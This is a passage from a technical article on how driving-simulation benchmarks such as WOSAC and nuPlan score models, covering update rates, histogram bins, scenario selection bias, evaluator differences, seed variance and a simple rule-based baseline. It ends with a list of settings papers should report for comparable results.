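An eight-second rollout needs 8 model calls at one call a second, instead of 80 at ten a second. Errors then have fewer chances to build up, and slower replanning greatly raised the score in the Wayformer experiment. But cars also react more slowly. A car at 25 m/s can travel 25 metres before its model receives data showing that the truck ahead has braked.

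The interpolation method also affects the score. Suppose a model moves a car 10 metres in one second and 12 metres in the next. Straight-line interpolation keeps the speed at 10 m/s, then raises it to 12 m/s within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 20 m/s². A smooth curve through the same points can spread the change over a second, at about 2 m/s². The two trajectories have nearly the same positions but very different acceleration likelihoods.

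Many leading models, including SMART and UniMM, update every half-second, which Lin and colleagues consider similar to real drivers' response times. Hagedorn and colleagues kept this interval when they put SMART into nuPlan, which runs at 10 Hz. If the ego vehicle starts a lane change just after an update, the SMART vehicles can't respond for almost half a second, while IDM vehicles recompute their acceleration at every step. Some of the difference between planners' scores in IDM and SMART traffic may come from this delay rather than from what SMART learned about human driving.

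### Where the histogram bins lie

WOSAC's likelihoods also depend on the width of the histogram bins. Suppose a car's simulated speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 20 m/s. A logged speed in that range has a probability of about 0.1 with bins 1 m/s wide and about 0.2 with bins 2 m/s wide, even though the driving is the same. Waymo adjusted the bins in 2024, which is another reason likelihoods from 2023 and 2024 aren't comparable.

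The sudden jumps at bin edges that Cornelisse criticises are largest next to an empty bin. If a car's 80 logged speeds each have a probability of 0.1 and one of them shifts by a centimetre per second into an empty bin, that speed's probability falls to about 0.00004. This reduces the average of the logarithms, which lowers the car's likelihood for speed by 9%.

Jumps like this could matter in a test on a few hundred scenes, because fewer of them cancel out. A *kernel density estimate*, which spreads each simulated value smoothly over nearby values, would remove them. Waymo mentions this method as an alternative to the histogram in its description of the evaluation, so anyone who uses it should report that.

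### Which scenarios are in the test

The number of scenarios in Val14 varies between papers. Dauner and colleagues used 1,118, while Hagedorn and colleagues used 1,090 because they excluded runs that failed to start in reactive mode. A planner that averages 93 on the smaller set would average 90.7 on the larger one if it scored zero in all 28 missing scenarios, and 93.2 if it scored 100 in all of them. The actual effect seems small. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92 in one paper and 93 in the other, and the IDM planner scores 77 in both.

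Test14-hard has a more serious problem. For each scenario type, it contains the 20 scenarios out of 100 candidates in which PDM-Closed scored lowest. These include scenarios that are hard for all planners, but also some in which only PDM-Closed did badly.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose PDM-Closed and a rival are equally good. Each scores 100 in 90 of the 100 candidates and zero in the other 10. The 20 selected scenarios contain all 10 of PDM-Closed's failures and 10 of its successes, so it scores 50. The rival's score depends on how many failures the two planners share:

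| Shared failures | PDM-Closed | Equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 of 10 | 50 | 72 |
| 1 of 10 (about what chance would give) | 50 | 90 |

Published scores suggest a smaller bias. In the results from Hagedorn and colleagues, PDM-Closed and CaRL both score 93 on Val14 with IDM traffic, but on Test14-hard PDM-Closed scores 76 and CaRL scores 85. PDM-Closed loses 17 points between the two sets, while the seven other planners in the previous section's comparison of IDM and SMART traffic lose 13 on average, which would put the bias at around 4 points. This is a rough estimate, since a planner may also lose fewer points because it is better at hard scenes. PlanTF, which was not used to select the scenarios, loses 18 points, so they are not hard only for PDM-Closed.

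A benchmark can avoid this bias by choosing scenes from the log alone. To choose the interactive scenes in BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues score each recorded drive. The score counts, among other things, road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, road users within 40 metres, and time steps with a time to collision below three seconds. They halve the score if the ego vehicle can reach its goal without a turn or lane change.

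PDM-Closed also does badly on these scenes. They weren't chosen based on any planner's past failures, so its poor results are at least partly due to a real limitation, its inability to change lanes.

### Official servers and local evaluators

Waymo limits each team to three test-set submissions every 30 days. Researchers therefore do most of their development with a local copy of the evaluator, usually on a small sample of scenes. Lin and colleagues used 150 validation scenes to choose their designs, then trained the chosen models on the full dataset and submitted them to the official server:

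| Version of UniMM | Local, 150 scenes | Official, validation set | Official, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.7591 | 0.7618 | 0.7621 |
| Anchor-free | 0.7624 | 0.7631 | 0.7628 |
| Anchor-based, 0.5 s | 0.7674 | 0.7674 | 0.7675 |
| Anchor-based, 4 s | 0.7686 | 0.7687 | 0.7684 |

(The versions differ in how they represent possible motions and how far ahead they predict.)

The ranking is the same in all three columns, and the local scores are within 0.003 of the official ones. This agreement is partly luck, because the models in the first column were trained on only a fifth of the training scenes. The two official columns cover the same models and differ by at most 0.0003. With about 44,000 scenes in each set, the choice between validation and test scenes hardly affects the scores.

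SMART-R1 scored 0.011 higher on the official test set than on its developers' 2% sample of the validation set. The sample may contain unusually difficult scenes, or the local tests may have used the 2024 metrics. The gap is close to the 0.0145 that UniMM gained from the 2025 metrics.

Reimplementations add further differences. The PufferDrive evaluator from Emerge Lab runs on graphics processors, which makes it 30 to 100 times faster than Waymo's. It keeps the original logic and weights, but PufferDrive gives its own driving models destinations, and WOSAC doesn't provide any. By default, the evaluator uses only the first 100 scenes in a folder.

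A small SMART model trained with CAT-K shows the size of the effect:

| Evaluation | Realism | Exact copy of the log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test set | 0.785 | – | – |
| PufferDrive, 10,000 validation scenes | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.954 |
| PufferDrive, 229 scenes without labelled collisions or road departures | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.968 |

The model scores 0.010 higher in PufferDrive and another 0.010 higher on the clean scenes. Dividing by the score of an exact copy, as Cornelisse suggests, doesn't remove the second gain, because the copy scores almost the same on both sets. This is probably because labelling errors lower the model's score but not the score of a copy that repeats them.

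Baselines with the same name can differ even more. The "random agent" in the WOSAC paper jumps between random positions and scores 0.155. PufferDrive's random policy scores 0.497 on the 10,000 scenes, probably because it picks random controls for a simulated car that still has to move like a real one. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above the WOSAC paper's random baseline but only slightly above PufferDrive's.

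Waymax has its own metrics, which are not WOSAC scores. According to Waymo's documentation, Waymax reports distance from the log, overlaps between road users, and road departures by default. Entrants can also generate their WOSAC rollouts in Waymax, so "evaluated in Waymax" could refer to either kind of score.

Scores with the same label can also use different formulas. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scores 93 on Val14 and 64 on BehaviorBench's random scenes. BehaviorBench uses different scenes and also requires the planner to reach its goal. For a successful drive, 50% of its score depends on alignment with the lane, 30% on staying near the lane's centre and 20% on comfort.

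### Variation between training runs

Training the same model with different random seeds can produce different drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their PPO model three times and report the standard deviation of its scores. On random scenes, it ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the traffic. In every kind of traffic, the gap between the PPO model and PDM-Closed is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation. Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal of their ranking, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

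Random seeds affect scores more on interactive scenes, where the hybrid of PDM-Closed and PPO has a standard deviation of 2.1 to 5.6 points across seeds. The hybrid leads in all traffic except among cautious drivers, where it scores 39.1 points and PPO alone scores 40.1. With standard deviations of 4.7 and 2.6 points, that difference is too small to show that PPO alone is better.

WOSAC comparisons usually give one score per model, without the spread across repeated runs, so readers cannot tell whether a lead of 0.001 comes from a better design. RLFTSim scores 0.7844 in the SMART-R1 paper and 0.7857 in the later comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, perhaps because its developers submitted an improved version. That difference is as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on the current leaderboard. Small training choices have similar effects. When SMART-R1's developers varied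 how strongly they penalised the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, the score on their validation sample ranged from 0.7724 to 0.7740.

### What a simple baseline can score

*SHRED* (Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues) tested how well simple rules perform in a related competition, Waymo's 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge. Entrants receive the map, about one second of the ego vehicle's motion and the number of road users of each type, and must both place the road users and move them. The score uses the same ten features and weights as WOSAC, but covers every road user instead of a selection.

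SHRED puts pedestrians beside the road and leaves them standing there. It places cyclists and some of the cars on lane centre lines, where IDM controls their speed, and parks the remaining cars off the road. The researchers then added one component at a time:

| Version | Interaction | Map | Kinematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.719 | 0.541 | 0.275 | 0.568 |
| IDM along lane centre lines | 0.705 | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.599 |
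| + stopping at red lights | 0.705 | 0.553 | 0.491 | 0.609 |
| + learned estimate of how many road users are off the road | 0.705 | 0.573 | 0.490 | 0.616 |
| + forced collisions | 0.723 | 0.572 | 0.490 | 0.624 |

IDM cars had fewer collisions than the logs, so their interaction score was lower than that of cars driving blindly at constant velocity. Fauth and colleagues found that logs with many pedestrians also contain many collisions, often because of sensor noise or because the software had detected a pedestrian inside a car. So whenever a scene had more than four pedestrians, they made every second pedestrian collide. This change (last row) raised the total score by 0.008, almost as much as making cars stop at red lights did (0.010).

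SHRED scored 0.624, enough for third place, while a copy of the log scores only 0.692. Another test shows that a simulation can reach similar scores without responding to the scene. The researchers averaged each feature's distribution over all 430 validation scenes and used the same averages as the "simulation" for every scene. This scored 0.633, more than SHRED, although it contains no cars, roads or interactions. Using the distributions from only the first three frames of each log scored 0.672, so most of the score depends on placing the road users well at the start.

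WOSAC is a harder test in this respect because it supplies the starting positions and builds a separate histogram for each road user, so a model that used one average for everyone would score worse. But it uses the same labels and gives collisions the same weight, so a model could still raise its score by learning which road users are likely to be labeled as colliding.

### What a paper needs to state

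For others to compare a score with their own, a paper should give at least these settings:

| | WOSAC realism score | nuPlan closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Year of the metrics, weights, histogram settings, and whether the official server or a local evaluator computed the score | Version of the simulator, and any changes to the controller or scoring formula |
| Scenes | Dataset split, number of scenes and selection rule | Name of the set, number of scenarios and all exclusions |
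| Update rate | Model calls per second and interpolation method | Rates of the planner and of the traffic model |
| Inputs | Any goal or route that the model receives | Any information beyond the standard route and map |
| Traffic | Number of rollouts, how the model samples them, and which road users count | Log replay, IDM or a named learned model, and whether it samples its moves |
| Variation | Number of training runs and their spread | Number of training runs and their spread |
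| Reference | Score of an exact log copy on the same scenes | Score of a public planner in the same setup |

WOSAC entrants could also publish their rollouts. Anyone with the logged futures for those scenes could then recompute the score when Waymo next changes the metrics, without retraining or rerunning the model.
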